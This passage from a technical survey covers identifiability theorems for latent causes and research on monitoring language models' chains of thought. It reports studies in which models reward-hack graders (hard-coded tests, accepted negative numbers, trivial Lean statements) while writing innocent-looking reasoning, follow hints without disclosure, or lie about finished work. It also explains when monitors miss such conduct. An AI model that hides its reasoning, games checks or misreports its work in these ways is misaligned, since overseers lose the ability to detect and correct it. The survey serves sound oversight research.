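The example of the two normal causes shows why this helps. In condition 1, both have variance 1. In condition 2, the prompts cite everyone from first-year students to Nobel laureates, so the variance of Z₁ rises to 4 and Z₂'s stays at 1. The rotated causes are independent in condition 1, but in condition 2 their covariance is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so they are dependent and we can reject them.

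The condition has to affect the causes in different ways. If both variances rose to 4, the covariance of W₁ and W₂ would be zero again, and the rotation could not be ruled out. Changing only the means doesn't help either. If the mean of Z₁ rose from 0 to 2, W₁ and W₂ would still be independent normals, each with a mean √2 higher.

Khemakhem and colleagues extend the idea to nonlinear mixtures. Their theorem makes four main assumptions:

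- The data equal f(Z) plus independent noise, where f is injective, meaning that different causes always give different noiseless data.
- The causes are independent of each other once we know u.
- Given u, each cause has a distribution from an exponential family, a broad class that includes the normal.
- The parameters of those distributions change with u in sufficiently varied ways.

Unlimited data then determine the causes up to a transformation of each one and a linear mixture of the results. In many families, if u changes more than the averages, the mixture reduces to a reordering, so each recovered variable corresponds to exactly one true cause, although its scale may be stretched or bent. On synthetic data with known causes, Khemakhem and colleagues found that their method closely approximated the true joint distribution of data and causes, while an ordinary variational autoencoder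 did not.

Two of these assumptions are doubtful for a monitor. The first is that the causes are independent given u. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) notes that this rules out any other dependence between them, so the assumption fails if a model relies on the professor because it finds the passage unclear. The second is injectivity, which fails whenever the monitor sees only answers, because following the evidence and following the hint give the same answer when the two agree. Injectivity is more plausible when the monitor sees activations, which carry much more information.

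*Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) puts labels, environments and interventions into one framework. An attribute a sets the distribution of the concepts c, which generate the data. The paper tracks log p(c | a) − log p(c | a₀), where everything that condition a shares with a reference condition a₀ cancels. In our example, this difference equals 3Z₁²/8 − log 2. It depends only on Z₁, which is why the change of variance singles out Z₁.

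They use this quantity mainly to show when a model that fits the observed conditions will also be right about new ones. Under their technical assumptions, if two models agree on every observed condition, a recoding of the concepts that preserves these log ratios must link them. With that recoding fixed, the two models agree on a new condition exactly when the recoding preserves the log ratio there too. A monitor tested only on mild prompts could therefore fit perfectly and still be wrong about hostile ones, unless its assumptions about the model guarantee that the recoding also preserves the log ratios for hostile prompts.

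### Interventions on the causes

If someone could hold Z₁ constant in the first example, the activation would vary only along the direction (1, 2), which shows exactly how Z₂ enters it. Holding Z₂ constant would leave the direction (2, 1). Under the rotated description, holding W₁ constant would leave the direction (1, 1), so these experiments can distinguish descriptions that passive data cannot, even when every cause is normally distributed. However, Zhang and colleagues note that even perfect interventions on each cause in a fully linear model leave the order and scale of the causes undetermined.

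Interventions also help when the causes affect each other. In their comparison of causal and traditional representation learning, Li and colleagues require that an intervention on one cause may change only that cause and its descendants in the causal graph. If changing deference alters how clear the passage seems, but changing clarity does not alter deference, we know that the arrow runs from deference to clarity.

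A monitor cannot change the latent causes directly. It can edit a prompt or an activation, but confirming that the edit changes only Z₁ requires already knowing how the network represents Z₁. For example, replacing "professor" with "student" in the hint probably reduces deference, but it might also change the model's estimate of the question's difficulty.

### Sparse connections

Another approach is to assume that each cause affects only a few things. Suppose the monitor records three entries:

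x₁ = Z₁, x₂ = Z₂ and x₃ = Z₁ + Z₂.

The description with Z₁ and Z₂ has four links between causes and entries. After the 45-degree rotation there are five, because x₁ and x₂ each depend on both W₁ and W₂, and x₃ depends on W₂ alone. Every rotation except a multiple of 90 degrees gives at least five links, so a preference for few links picks out Z₁ and Z₂.

A preference for sparse explanations selects the sparser candidates even if the real causes are W₁ and W₂, so it is safe only if the system is sparse. Similarly, a preference for simple explanations of behaviour is safe only if the true goal is simple.

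Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, turn the preference into a theorem about concepts arranged in levels, such as a cat's face and its eyes. They assume causal minimality, the principle that the true causal model is the simplest one that explains the data. Their conditions are:

- At every level, the concepts and some independent noise together produce the image through a smooth, reversible map, so the image alone fixes the concepts.
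- The probability densities are smooth.
- A concept that depends on n lower-level concepts takes at least n + 1 values that shift their distribution in linearly independent ways.
- Each lower-level concept has a unique set of connections, in the sense that some of the variables it links to have no other such concept in common. In the three-entry example, x₁ and x₃ share only Z₁.
- The fitted model gives no concept more connections of this kind than the true model does.

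Each recovered concept is then an invertible function of exactly one true concept. The researchers applied the approach to two image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Flux.1-Schnell, by extracting sparse features at three noise levels. Suppressing the features for nudity in Stable Diffusion cut a nudity detector's score on one benchmark from 17.8 to 0.25. This is good evidence that the features are effective controls, but much weaker evidence that they are the unique causes, because another set of features might control the images equally well. The right amount of sparsity was also hard to choose. With too little, the concept graphs were dense and difficult to interpret, and with too much, they lost structure needed to explain the image. The theorem defines the limit in terms of the true graph, which is unknown.

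The data must also be varied enough. Kong, Xie and colleagues give the example of a knight and a horse: if the two always appear together, a method would learn them as one fused concept. Li and colleagues call it block-level identifiability when we can recover a group of causes but not separate its members. If a model flatters the user in every recorded case where it follows a hint, the monitor may find a single cause for both behaviours. To separate them, it would need cases with flattery but no hint-following, or the reverse.

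### Three independent signals

For the hinted question, the monitor has to recover a discrete cause, the reason R, which is either "evidence" or "hint" and varies from question to question. Suppose the monitor has k yes-or-no signals for each question. One might be whether the chain of thought mentions the professor, and another whether a classifier detects hint-following in the activations. The key assumption is conditional independence, which means that once we know R, knowing one signal doesn't help us predict the others.

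There are 2k + 1 unknowns: λ, the share of questions on which the model follows the hint, and two probabilities for each of the k signals, one for each value of R. The signals have 2ᵏ possible combinations, whose probabilities must sum to 1, so the data give 2ᵏ − 1 equations.

| Signals | Unknowns | Equations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |

Two signals are therefore not enough. Here are two accounts that fit the same data:

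| | Account A | Account B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions on which the model follows the hint | 50% | 40% |
| Signal 1 fires if it followed the hint / the evidence | 80% / 20% | 95% / 20% |
| Signal 2 fires if it followed the hint / the evidence | 80% / 20% | 80% / 30% |

Under both accounts, the two signals fire together on 34% of questions, neither fires on 34%, and each fires alone on 16%, so the monitor can't determine even how often the model follows hints.

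A third signal solves this. Let aᵢ be the difference between signal i's probabilities of firing under the two reasons. Conditional independence implies that the covariance of signals i and j is

cᵢⱼ = λ(1 − λ)aᵢaⱼ.

Let t be the average product of all three signals' deviations from their means. This equals λ(1 − λ)(1 − 2λ)a₁a₂a₃, so

t² / (c₁₂c₁₃c₂₃) = (1 − 2λ)² / (λ(1 − λ)).

The monitor can measure everything on the left, and the right side determines λ, except that λ and 1 − λ give the same value. The monitor can then calculate each signal's accuracy without any correct labels, using formulas such as a₁² = c₁₂c₁₃ / (c₂₃λ(1 − λ)). If all three covariances are 0.09 and t is 0, then λ is 0.5 and each aᵢ² is 0.36. A signal that fires half the time overall must then fire on 80% of questions in one class and 20% in the other.

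The method breaks down if any signal is uninformative, because the formulas then divide by zero. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2008), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, show how to handle such exceptions in general. Using Joseph Kruskal's theorem about three-way tables, they prove that many models of this kind are generically identifiable, which means that the exceptional parameter values have measure zero and a randomly chosen model would almost never have them. When there are more than three signals, they sort the signals into three groups and treat each group as one signal with many values. For r hidden classes, the number of binary signals that suffices grows only in proportion to log₂ r. Their argument assumes that we know r.

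Being close to an exception is also a problem in practice. Suppose λ is 0.5 and every signal fires half the time. If one signal has an a of only 0.05 and another has an a of 0.6, their covariance is 0.0075. Reducing the standard error to a third of that covariance would take about 10,000 questions.

Counting equations is also only a rough guide. Allman and colleagues cite an example with three hidden classes and four binary signals, which gives 15 equations for 14 unknowns. The distributions the model can produce form a set with only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many parameter values fit the same data.

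For monitors, conditional independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose all three signals are 80% accurate, but the classifiers behind signals 1 and 2 were trained on the same examples and tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose this raises the covariance of those two signals from 0.09 to 0.14. The formulas would then imply that signals 1 and 2 are 87% accurate and signal 3 is 74% accurate. The monitor would give too much weight to the two signals that share errors and too little to the independent one.

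Three signals are enough to get an answer, but the data can't reveal this error, because seven unknowns can fit seven equations exactly. A monitor should therefore have at least four signals. A fourth independent signal leaves six equations to spare, which can be used as checks. For instance, conditional independence requires that c₁₂c₃₄ = c₁₃c₂₄. If the fourth signal is also 80% accurate, the left side is 0.0126 and the right side is 0.0081, so the monitor would detect that something is wrong.

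### What an anchor adds

Replacing λ with 1 − λ and reversing the sign of every aᵢ leaves all the formulas unchanged. The signals therefore sort questions into two classes without showing which is "hint". With r classes, all r! ways to assign the names fit equally well.

A single anchor, meaning a case whose true cause is known, can settle which labels are correct. Suppose the monitor replaces the passage with irrelevant text, so that only the hint can guide the answer, and all three signals fire. The probability of all three firing is 0.8³ = 0.512 if the labels are correct and 0.2³ = 0.008 if they are swapped, so even odds become 64:1 in favour of the correct labels. The monitor could instead assume that its signals are right more often than wrong, but that would be risky if the model had learned to conceal its reasons.

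Showing that the classes are related to R is harder. The theorem recovers whichever two-valued variable makes the signals independent, which could be the question's difficulty. A hard question with an irrelevant passage would then seem to confirm the label "hint". To rule this out, the monitor needs known cases of both reasons, on both easy and hard questions.

Continuous causes also need a fixed scale, because most theorems recover them only up to a change of scale. Zhang and colleagues point out that specific values then have no stable meaning. If a monitor reports that a model's deference is 0.7, neither that number nor an alarm threshold can be interpreted until someone fixes the scale. Their own theorem concerns binary causes that influence each other and have sparse links to the data. It shows that, except for a set of parameters of measure zero, passive data determine the causes and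 their causal graph up to the order of the labels. Their estimation method recovers the graph up to Markov equivalence, which can leave the direction of some arrows open. They tested it in simulations, on educational assessments and on synthetic images. It is unclear whether a language model's reasons are discrete in this way, since a model could give some weight to both the passage and the professor.

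### Theorems about next-token prediction

Language models learn by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, ask whether this is enough for a model to recover the concepts behind a text. In their setup, discrete concepts c, connected by any acyclic causal graph, generate both the context x and the next token y. The model turns the context into a vector f(x) in its final layer, which determines its predictions. The theorem states that, approximately,

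f(x) = A[log p(c = cᵢ | x)]ᵢ + b.

The bracket lists the log-probability of every possible combination of concepts given the context, A is a fixed matrix, and b is a constant vector. The result relies on these assumptions:

- The model's predictions match the true distribution of next tokens.
- If f(x) has d entries, there are d + 1 tokens whose output vectors differ in linearly independent directions.
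- The context and next token together almost determine the concepts.
- Changing from one of these tokens to another changes the probabilities of the concepts very little, both with and without the context.

This result is weaker than "up to a linear map" suggests. Twenty binary concepts have about a million combinations, while f(x) might have 4,096 entries. A would then have 4,096 rows and about a million columns, so we couldn't invert it, and different beliefs about the concepts could produce the same vector. To find a particular concept, we would still need anchors, such as pairs of contexts that differ only in that concept. The difference between their vectors gives a direction for the concept.

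In simulations with known concepts, Liu and colleagues found that linear classifiers recovered the concepts more accurately when the text contained more information about them, as the theorem predicts. For real models, they used 27 pairs that each differ in one binary concept, and compared each concept's direction with the weights of classifiers trained to detect the concepts. In models from the Llama, Pythia and DeepSeek families, each direction matched its own classifier well and the others poorly. This is consistent with the theorem but a fairly weak test of it, because the classifiers learned from the same pairs that defined the directions. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions also tend to be nearly perpendicular, so the poor matches with other classifiers are weak evidence.

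The larger limitation for a monitor is that these concepts cause the text but may not cause the model's answer. A model that reads a deferential student's essay may represent the student's deference accurately without being deferential itself. To find out whether the representation affects the answer, someone would have to change the representation and see whether the answer changes.

### Causes that unfold over time

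Language models produce text one token at a time, and earlier causes affect later ones. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, use this as a source of variation. They assume that each activation is a linear mixture of latent concepts, and that each concept is a weighted sum of earlier concepts, other concepts at the same token, and independent noise. Their main conditions are:

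- The concepts have a smooth probability density that is positive everywhere.
- Earlier concepts change the distribution of later ones in enough linearly independent ways. With n concepts, this takes at least 4n distinct values of each earlier concept.
- The links are sparse, in that no concept has a neighbour that is also linked to all of its other neighbours.
- The fitted model uses as few links as possible.

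The concepts are then identifiable up to order and scale. If linked concepts at the same token also have different earlier causes, the causal graph is identifiable too. Earlier methods modelled the noise as normal, but rotating independent normal noise leaves its distribution unchanged, so Song and colleagues used a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak.

On synthetic data, the correlation between true and recovered concepts averaged about 0.9 for up to 1,024 dimensions. An earlier method ran out of memory above 200 dimensions. Song and colleagues then looked for known patterns in real text, such as legal documents in which "APPEALS" comes before "AFFIRMED". They scored each method by the size of the relevant coefficient relative to the spread of all coefficients. On legal text, their method scored 19.95 and a standard alternative scored 0.54. The gap probably overstates the improvement,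 because their method pushes most coefficients towards zero, which reduces the spread.

The method also found plausible links in activations from Pythia-160m, a small language model, such as one from adjectives of nationality to the nouns that follow them. Nobody knows the true concepts in that model, so we can't check whether the links are correct. The main examples also use 3,072 concepts for activations with 768 entries. A linear mixture of that many concepts is not invertible, so the theorem doesn't cover these examples.

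### Discrete causes behind reasoning traces

The theorem closest to a monitor's task concerns written reasoning. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models a reasoning trace as the result of hidden discrete choices. Some determine which skill to use, such as substitution, and others determine which earlier result to use it on. For example, the line after 2(x + 3) = 14 reveals whether the hidden choice was to divide (x + 3 = 7) or to expand (2x + 6 = 14).

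The proof extends the idea behind the three-signals result. If a clue in the trace depends on a hidden choice with two states, then its relationship with the rest of the trace is a mixture of only two patterns, however many values the clue can take. An observer can detect this bottleneck, group the clues that share it, and then work upwards to higher-level choices. The theorem requires that:

- independences and bottlenecks in the data reflect the causal structure and are not coincidences;
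- each choice allows only some of the conceivable combinations of lower-level steps;
- those steps completely determine the choice, which draws no unnecessary distinctions between them;
- each choice has a clue that depends on it alone and has more possible values than the choice does, and the rest of the trace is varied enough to reveal the bottleneck;
- two states of a choice differ exactly when their observable consequences differ;
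- no two hidden choices have identical connections, and none is split into redundant parts.

An observer with unlimited traces could then recover every hidden choice, up to the names of its states.

These conditions exclude the case that matters most for detecting unfaithful reasoning, in which a model writes the same derivation from the passage whether it followed the evidence or the hint. In that case, the trace does not determine R, and both values of R have the same consequences in the text, so R violates the conditions. A monitor can use the theorem to identify which steps the text contains, but not to show that those steps produced the answer.

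Kong, Liu and colleagues also prove that if curated examples include only some of the valid traces for each problem, a learner cannot tell whether other valid traces exist. When the examples cover 70% of the valid traces by probability, two distributions of traces can match everything the learner sees and still differ by 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 2. The same limit applies to a monitor that learns what normal reasoning looks like from a filtered set of transcripts.

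The experiments used puzzles in which a model applies a series of operations to a string of text. The model first learned from three-step examples, then was trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Its accuracy on new four-step puzzles rose from 4.8% to 42.6% when the reinforcement learning used three-step puzzles, and to 14.8% when it used single steps. These results support the view that models can learn reusable steps from longer traces, but the experiments didn't test whether an observer can recover the model's hidden choices.

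### Which assumptions a monitor can check

These theorems also assume that the fitted model matches the data perfectly, which real training does not achieve. Li and colleagues tested several causal constraints on the CausalVerse benchmark and found that how well the constraints worked depended strongly on the accompanying training task. Recovery therefore depends on both whether an assumption is true and whether the monitor's method can use it. The monitor can create some of the assumed conditions itself, but it can only check others for signs of failure.

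| Assumption | What it buys | Could a monitor check or create it? |
|---|---|---|
| Causes are independent, mixed linearly, and at most one is normal | Each cause, up to order and scale | It can test whether the recovered causes are independent and non-normal. It can't create the condition. |
| An observed condition changes the causes in different ways | Each cause, up to order and a change of scale, even in nonlinear mixtures | It can vary prompts or settings. It can't easily confirm that the causes are independent within each condition. |
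| Interventions change one cause at a time | Order and scale remain open, but the direction of causal arrows can be settled | It can edit prompts and activations. Showing that an edit reaches only one cause requires separate evidence. |
| Connections are sparse | Each cause, up to order and a change of scale | It can prefer sparse explanations, but can't verify that the true system is sparse. |
| Three informative signals are independent given the cause | How common each hidden class is and how accurate each signal is, up to swapping labels | It can build signals from different kinds of evidence. A fourth signal lets it test for shared errors. |
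| Next-token predictions are accurate, and text almost determines its concepts | A linear map of the log-probabilities of combinations of concepts | It can check that output vectors are diverse enough. It can't check how fully real text determines its concepts. |
| Earlier concepts affect later ones through sparse linear links | Concepts up to order and scale, and sometimes their causal graph | It can test how well the linear model predicts activations, but a good fit doesn't prove that the links are real. |
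| Every hidden choice leaves a distinct mark on the reasoning trace | The choices, up to the names of their states | It can't check this from traces alone, because a choice that leaves no mark is invisible there. |
| Some cases have a known cause (anchors) | The meaning of each recovered class | It can construct such cases, but has to show that they resemble the cases it wants to explain. |

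## When does a model's chain of thought carry the real reason?

A monitor can often identify the steps in a chain of thought, but it must also determine whether those steps produced the answer. In the hinted question, the professor's remark might lead the model to write that professors are usually right, and that sentence might lead it to choose A. The text would then be a mediator, a variable through which one thing causes another. Alternatively, the remark might settle the answer before the model writes anything, and the model might then write the same text only to justify it.

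When a model answers, its input includes its chain of thought, which can therefore always influence the answer. But the input also includes the prompt, so the answer doesn't have to depend on the chain of thought.

### How much the text can add to the prompt

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, work out how much a chain of thought can help a monitor. They use four variables (some of these letters had other meanings in earlier sections):

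- X, the prompt;
- Z, the chain of thought, which depends on X;
- O, the output, which depends on X and Z;
- Y, the property the monitor wants to detect, which depends only on X and O. For example, Y might be whether a program cheats by hard-coding the answers to its tests.

They compare two ideal monitors that know exactly how the model behaves. One sees only the prompt, while the other also reads the chain of thought. The uplift δ is the difference in their accuracy, and it satisfies

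0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X)).

The conditional mutual information I(Y; Z | X) measures how much, on average, reading Z reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows X. If it is zero, the text can't improve the monitor's accuracy.

The proof starts with an ideal monitor, which picks the most probable value of Y, so its expected accuracy is that value's probability. Reading Z can raise the highest probability by at most the total change in all the probabilities. Pinsker's inequality limits that change to √(2 KL), where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. Averaging KL over all the texts gives the mutual information, and moving the average inside the square root can only loosen the limit.

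Suppose a model cheats on half of its attempts at a coding task. Its reasoning contains a suspicious remark in 80% of the attempts where it cheats and 20% of the others. The remark raises the ideal monitor's accuracy from 50% to 80%, so δ is 0.30. The mutual information is 0.193 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), so the limit is √(2 × 0.193), or 0.62.

Some information about Y may not improve accuracy. Suppose the model cheats 10% of the time, and the remark appears in 40% of cheating attempts and 10% of honest ones. After seeing the remark, the monitor should raise its estimate of the probability of cheating from 10% to 31%. That is a good reason to look more closely, but "honest" is still the best guess, so δ is zero.

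### Why shared information is not enough

People often argue that a chain of thought is informative because the model's answer depends on it. Anwar and colleagues show that this is necessary for any uplift, but not sufficient. The information that the text shares with the output splits into two parts:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X).

The first part is information about Y, the property of interest, and the second is information about the rest of the output. Neither part can be negative, so a text that carries no information about the output also carries none about Y. But all of the information the text shares with the output could be in the second part.

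Suppose the model from the first example also chooses at random between a loop and a recursive function, independently of whether it cheats. The table compares three kinds of reasoning it might write.

| What the text contains | About the output | About cheating | About the rest | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The choice of loop or recursion | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
| The suspicious remark | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0 | 0.30 |
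| Both | 0.886 | 0.193 | 0.693 | 0.30 |

The first text shares more than three times as much information with the output as the second, but it doesn't help a monitor look for cheating.

A more serious limitation is that Y has to be a property of the output, and a model's reason usually isn't one. Suppose a model defers to the professor every time it sees a certain prompt. The prompt then determines the output, so the text adds no information about the output, and the uplift is zero for every property the theory covers. Yet the text might state that the model deferred to the professor. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their causal model may not apply when the monitor's target is the computation itself, or a trait of the model such as its awareness of being tested. The theory also ignores how hard the information is to extract, as they note, so a real monitor may learn a lot from text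 that gives an ideal monitor no new information.

### Two errors of real monitors

A real monitor has to estimate how the model behaves and what counts as the property. Anwar and colleagues write q for its estimate of the output given the prompt and text, and v for its judgement of whether an output has the property. The true versions are π and g. The monitor's accuracy falls short of the ideal by at most √(2ε), where

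ε ≤ E[KL(π(O | X, Z) ‖ q(O | X, Z))] + E[KL(g(Y | X, O) ‖ v(Y | X, O))].

The first term is the information gap, which is large when the monitor misunderstands what the text implies about the output. The second is the elicitation error, which is large when the monitor would misjudge the output even if shown it. For example, a monitor makes an elicitation error if it reads "I'll use a lookup table" and correctly predicts the code, but fails to recognise that using the table is cheating.

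Suppose that after a certain text the model cheats 60% of the time, but the monitor's estimate is 45%. The ideal monitor guesses "cheating" and is right 60% of the time, while the real one guesses "honest" and is right 40% of the time, so the loss is 0.20. The divergence is 0.045, which gives an upper bound of 0.30 on the loss under the formula.

Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to dominate in current models, because these models are not very good at hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. If a model did write in a private code, the information gap could be much larger. Using the model as its own monitor would remove that gap, since it would interpret the text exactly as it does when it answers. However, the elicitation error would remain, and a model with an incentive to hide its reasons would have the same incentive when acting as the monitor.

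### Reasoning that stops matching the output

Anwar and colleagues also trained models with reinforcement learning on three tasks that they could cheat on. In the coding task, a program could pass by hard-coding the answers to the two visible tests. In the mathematics task, the grader accepted any negative number. In the third task, the model translated mathematical statements into the formal language Lean, and a trivial statement passed if it compiled. A second language model read the chain of thought and judged whether the first model was cheating.

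The researchers compared three rewards: one for passing the task, one that also rewarded the model when the monitor judged it honest, and one that added a bonus for mutual information between the text and the output. The last column below is the accuracy of a monitor that always outputs "honest", which is 100% minus the cheating rate.

| Task and reward | Cheating | Monitor's accuracy | Always "honest" |
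|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, task only | 95.7% | 92.5% | 4.3% |
| Coding, plus monitor | 72.0% | 28.5% | 28.0% |
| Coding, plus monitor and information | 11.9% | 88.9% | 88.1% |
| Mathematics, task only | 99.1% | 31.9% | 0.9% |
| Mathematics, plus monitor | 96.9% | 6.4% | 3.1% |
| Mathematics, plus monitor and information | 1.3% | 94.3% | 98.7% |
| Lean, task only | 85.1% | 16.0% | 14.9% |
| Lean, plus monitor | 98.4% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
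| Lean, plus monitor and information | 25.8% | 51.2% | 74.3% |

The most important result is that the monitor missed most of the cheating in the task-only rows for mathematics and Lean, even though nothing in those runs rewarded the model for fooling a monitor. The model wrote reasoning that looked genuine, including correct intermediate steps, and then exploited the grader in its output. Writing a minus sign takes no working out, so the model didn't need to mention it in its reasoning.

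The information bonus greatly reduced cheating, so a monitor that always said "honest" would have done about as well as the actual monitor or better in those runs. The monitor's higher accuracy is therefore weak evidence that it got better at detecting cheating. Better evidence comes from a separate grader, which scored how completely the reasoning explained the answer on a scale from 0 to 4. The average score was 2.6 for coding and 2.5 for Lean, compared with 0.8 and 1.0 under the task-only reward. Copying the output into the reasoning would be an easy way to earn the bonus, and 53% of the Lean texts did contain the whole output, but deleting copied passages changed the monitor's accuracy by less than two percentage points on every task.

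### When the computation has to pass through the text

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give a structural reason to expect some reasoning to appear in the chain of thought. Nearly all leading language models are Transformers, which process each token through a fixed stack of layers, called a forward pass. A later layer can use the results of earlier layers, including those at earlier tokens. But a result from a late layer can't return to an early one unless the model writes it as a token and reads it back.

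Suppose each of a model's 60 layers can carry out one step of a calculation. A calculation with 200 steps, each of which depends on the one before, needs at least four passes, so the model must write down intermediate results at least three times. For tasks like this, the text is a mediator even if the model is disposed to hide its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues call this the necessity to think out loud, and distinguish it from a propensity to do so, which a model could lose through training or override if it detected that someone was monitoring it.

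The argument shows that the text contains information the model uses, but not that people can read it. For that, Korbak and colleagues rely on the further observation that models learn from human writing and by default use words roughly as people do. They also point out that other relevant reasoning may stay hidden. A model might need a page of working to solve a physics problem, but no text at all to decide to submit the professor's answer instead. In Anwar and colleagues' notation, necessity guarantees that I(O; Z | X) is positive, but not that I(Y; Z | X) is. The argument helps a monitor only when the bad behaviour itself takes a long calculation, which is probably true of planning complicated sabotage but not of telling a simple lie.

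### Eleven models with easy and hard hints

Emmons and colleagues tested the argument in 2025 with Google's Gemini models. They planted hints pointing to wrong answers in the material around multiple-choice science questions. Simple hints stated the answer, while complex hints gave a rule that the model had to use to calculate it. The models often followed simple hints without mentioning them. They rarely followed complex hints, and when they did, they often wrote out the calculation.

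*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) repeated the experiment on eleven models from six families. Each model was tested on 60 questions it had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts, since a model may be more likely to follow a hint when it cannot answer the question on its own. A language model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The main measure is the rate at which a model follows a hint without acknowledging it, minus the rate at which it picks the same wrong option when there is no hint.

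For simple hints, this excess ranged from 0.03 for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120B to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. For complex hints, it was close to zero in most models. Qwen3-32B and GPT-5.5 were at 0.05, and Qwen3.5-122B was at 0.17, but it received a different kind of complex hint.

These results are good evidence that hidden use of complex hints is rare, but weaker evidence that the chain of thought discloses hint use when it happens. If a model ignores a hint, there is no use to disclose, and Dhoot and colleagues can't tell whether the models were unable to work out the complex hints or were less inclined to act on them after reasoning explicitly. Claude Opus 4.8 is more informative because it still often followed complex hints, and its chain of thought almost always disclosed this.

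The researchers then measured necessity directly, as a model's accuracy at decoding a hint with a chain of thought minus its accuracy when it had to answer at once. They used five kinds of hint at three levels of difficulty. Necessity depended on both the model and the task, so a developer has to test each model separately. Most models needed written working to multiply large numbers, but the difference in accuracy was at most 0.12 for Opus 4.8, compared with 0.44 to 0.56 for GPT-5.5. Most models could solve the deductive puzzles without a chain of thought, but gpt-oss-120b could not.

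Models also tended to write out their use of hints when they didn't need to. Even where necessity was low, the rate of following a hint without mentioning it never exceeded 0.30 for any pairing of model and kind of hint, though nobody had told the models to conceal anything. This is encouraging for current monitoring, but much of the openness is a propensity, and Dhoot and colleagues warn that it might not survive training against a monitor.

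Training can change how openly a model admits to using a hint, even without a monitor. In the OLMo-3 family, whose developers publish intermediate versions, the model followed simple hints most often and most openly after supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates example answers. After the next stage, which trained it on preferences between pairs of answers, it followed hints less often but concealed them more, and tended to rework its argument until the hinted answer looked like its own conclusion. The final stage of reinforcement learning reduced hint-following further but didn't restore the openness.

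Newer models can also do more without text. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, and did so without written working, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Student time measures difficulty rather than the number of sequential steps, so we can't convert it into a number of layers. But the result does mean that models need the text for fewer tasks. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, add that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

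### How OpenAI measures monitorability

The largest set of tests comes from Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind the OpenAI report that the first section introduced. It has 13 evaluations of three types:

- Intervention tests change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the model.
- Process tests use problems with only a few known solutions. One asks for the speed of a muon, which experts could derive in three ways, each relying on particular theorems. If the model gets the right answer, the monitor should find one of those routes in its reasoning.
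- Outcome-property tests ask the monitor to predict something that the researchers can check in the output. For example, if a coding task is impossible and the tests still pass, the model must have cheated.

The basic score is the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate. A monitor that catches 90% of the cheating and clears 95% of the honest cases scores 0.855. One that guesses at random scores 0.25, and one that labels every case honest scores 0, however rare cheating is. The score therefore avoids the problem that accuracy has in the table above.

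Intervention tests need a different score because nobody can label the true reason in each case. Suppose a model without the hint guesses among four options, so it picks the hinted one 25% of the time. With the hint, it follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so it picks that option 85% of the time. The hint was the reason in 80 of those 85 cases, but the two rates differ by only 60 points. In 20 of those 80 cases, the model followed the hint but would have guessed the same option anyway. *Learning to Be Monitored* counts an outcome as caused by the intervention only if it would not have occurred otherwise, so it excludes these 20 cases.

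Guan and colleagues handle this by calculating the minimum share of hinted answers that must be due to the hint, which here is 60/85, or 71%. A monitor that flags 71% of the hinted answers gets a sensitivity score of 1, and one that flags 50% gets 0.50/(60/85), or about 0.71. They multiply this score by the geometric mean of the true negative rates with and without the hint. If those rates are 0.95 and 0.99, the monitor that flags 50% gets a final score of 0.69.

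This is a sensible use of partial identification but a lenient standard. A monitor could reach the minimum and still miss a quarter of the 80 cases, or flag some of the wrong ones. To check for wrong flags, the researchers wrote examples in which the model mentions the hint but gives the hinted answer for another reason. Their monitor rarely flagged these.

### Length, size and reinforcement learning

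Guan and colleagues found that monitors that saw only the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and answers. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. One of the exceptions fits the necessity argument well. In some tasks where the model's tools were broken and it could lie about having finished, they found lies that left no trace in the reasoning, probably because such a lie takes no calculation.

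OpenAI tested how a model's size affects monitorability by training a family of models over a hundredfold range of pretraining compute. A larger model does more computation per token, so it can do more reasoning inside its activations. At equal capability, a small model that reasoned for longer was generally easier to monitor than a large one that reasoned briefly. Choosing the small model takes more computing time and slightly reduces capability, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was well off the trend, so the size of the tax is uncertain.

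They also followed two large reinforcement learning runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Monitorability mostly tracked the length of the reasoning. It rose early and then stayed roughly level, apart from a considerable dip in the middle of the second run. In a separate run, they rewarded a model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Its chains of thought became much shorter, and some shrank to a single filler word such as "Weasel". Monitorability fell sharply, which shows that the tests can detect a large loss.

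The stable average scores in the two frontier runs are compatible with the results of Anwar and colleagues, in which ordinary reinforcement learning made reasoning misleading. Anwar and colleagues gave small models a grader with an obvious flaw and measured whether the models' reasoning revealed that they were exploiting it. OpenAI averaged over a broad set of tests, which could easily miss a serious problem confined to one kind of cheating. When OpenAI rewarded a model for avoiding three specific topics in its reasoning, only one of the 13 evaluations got worse.

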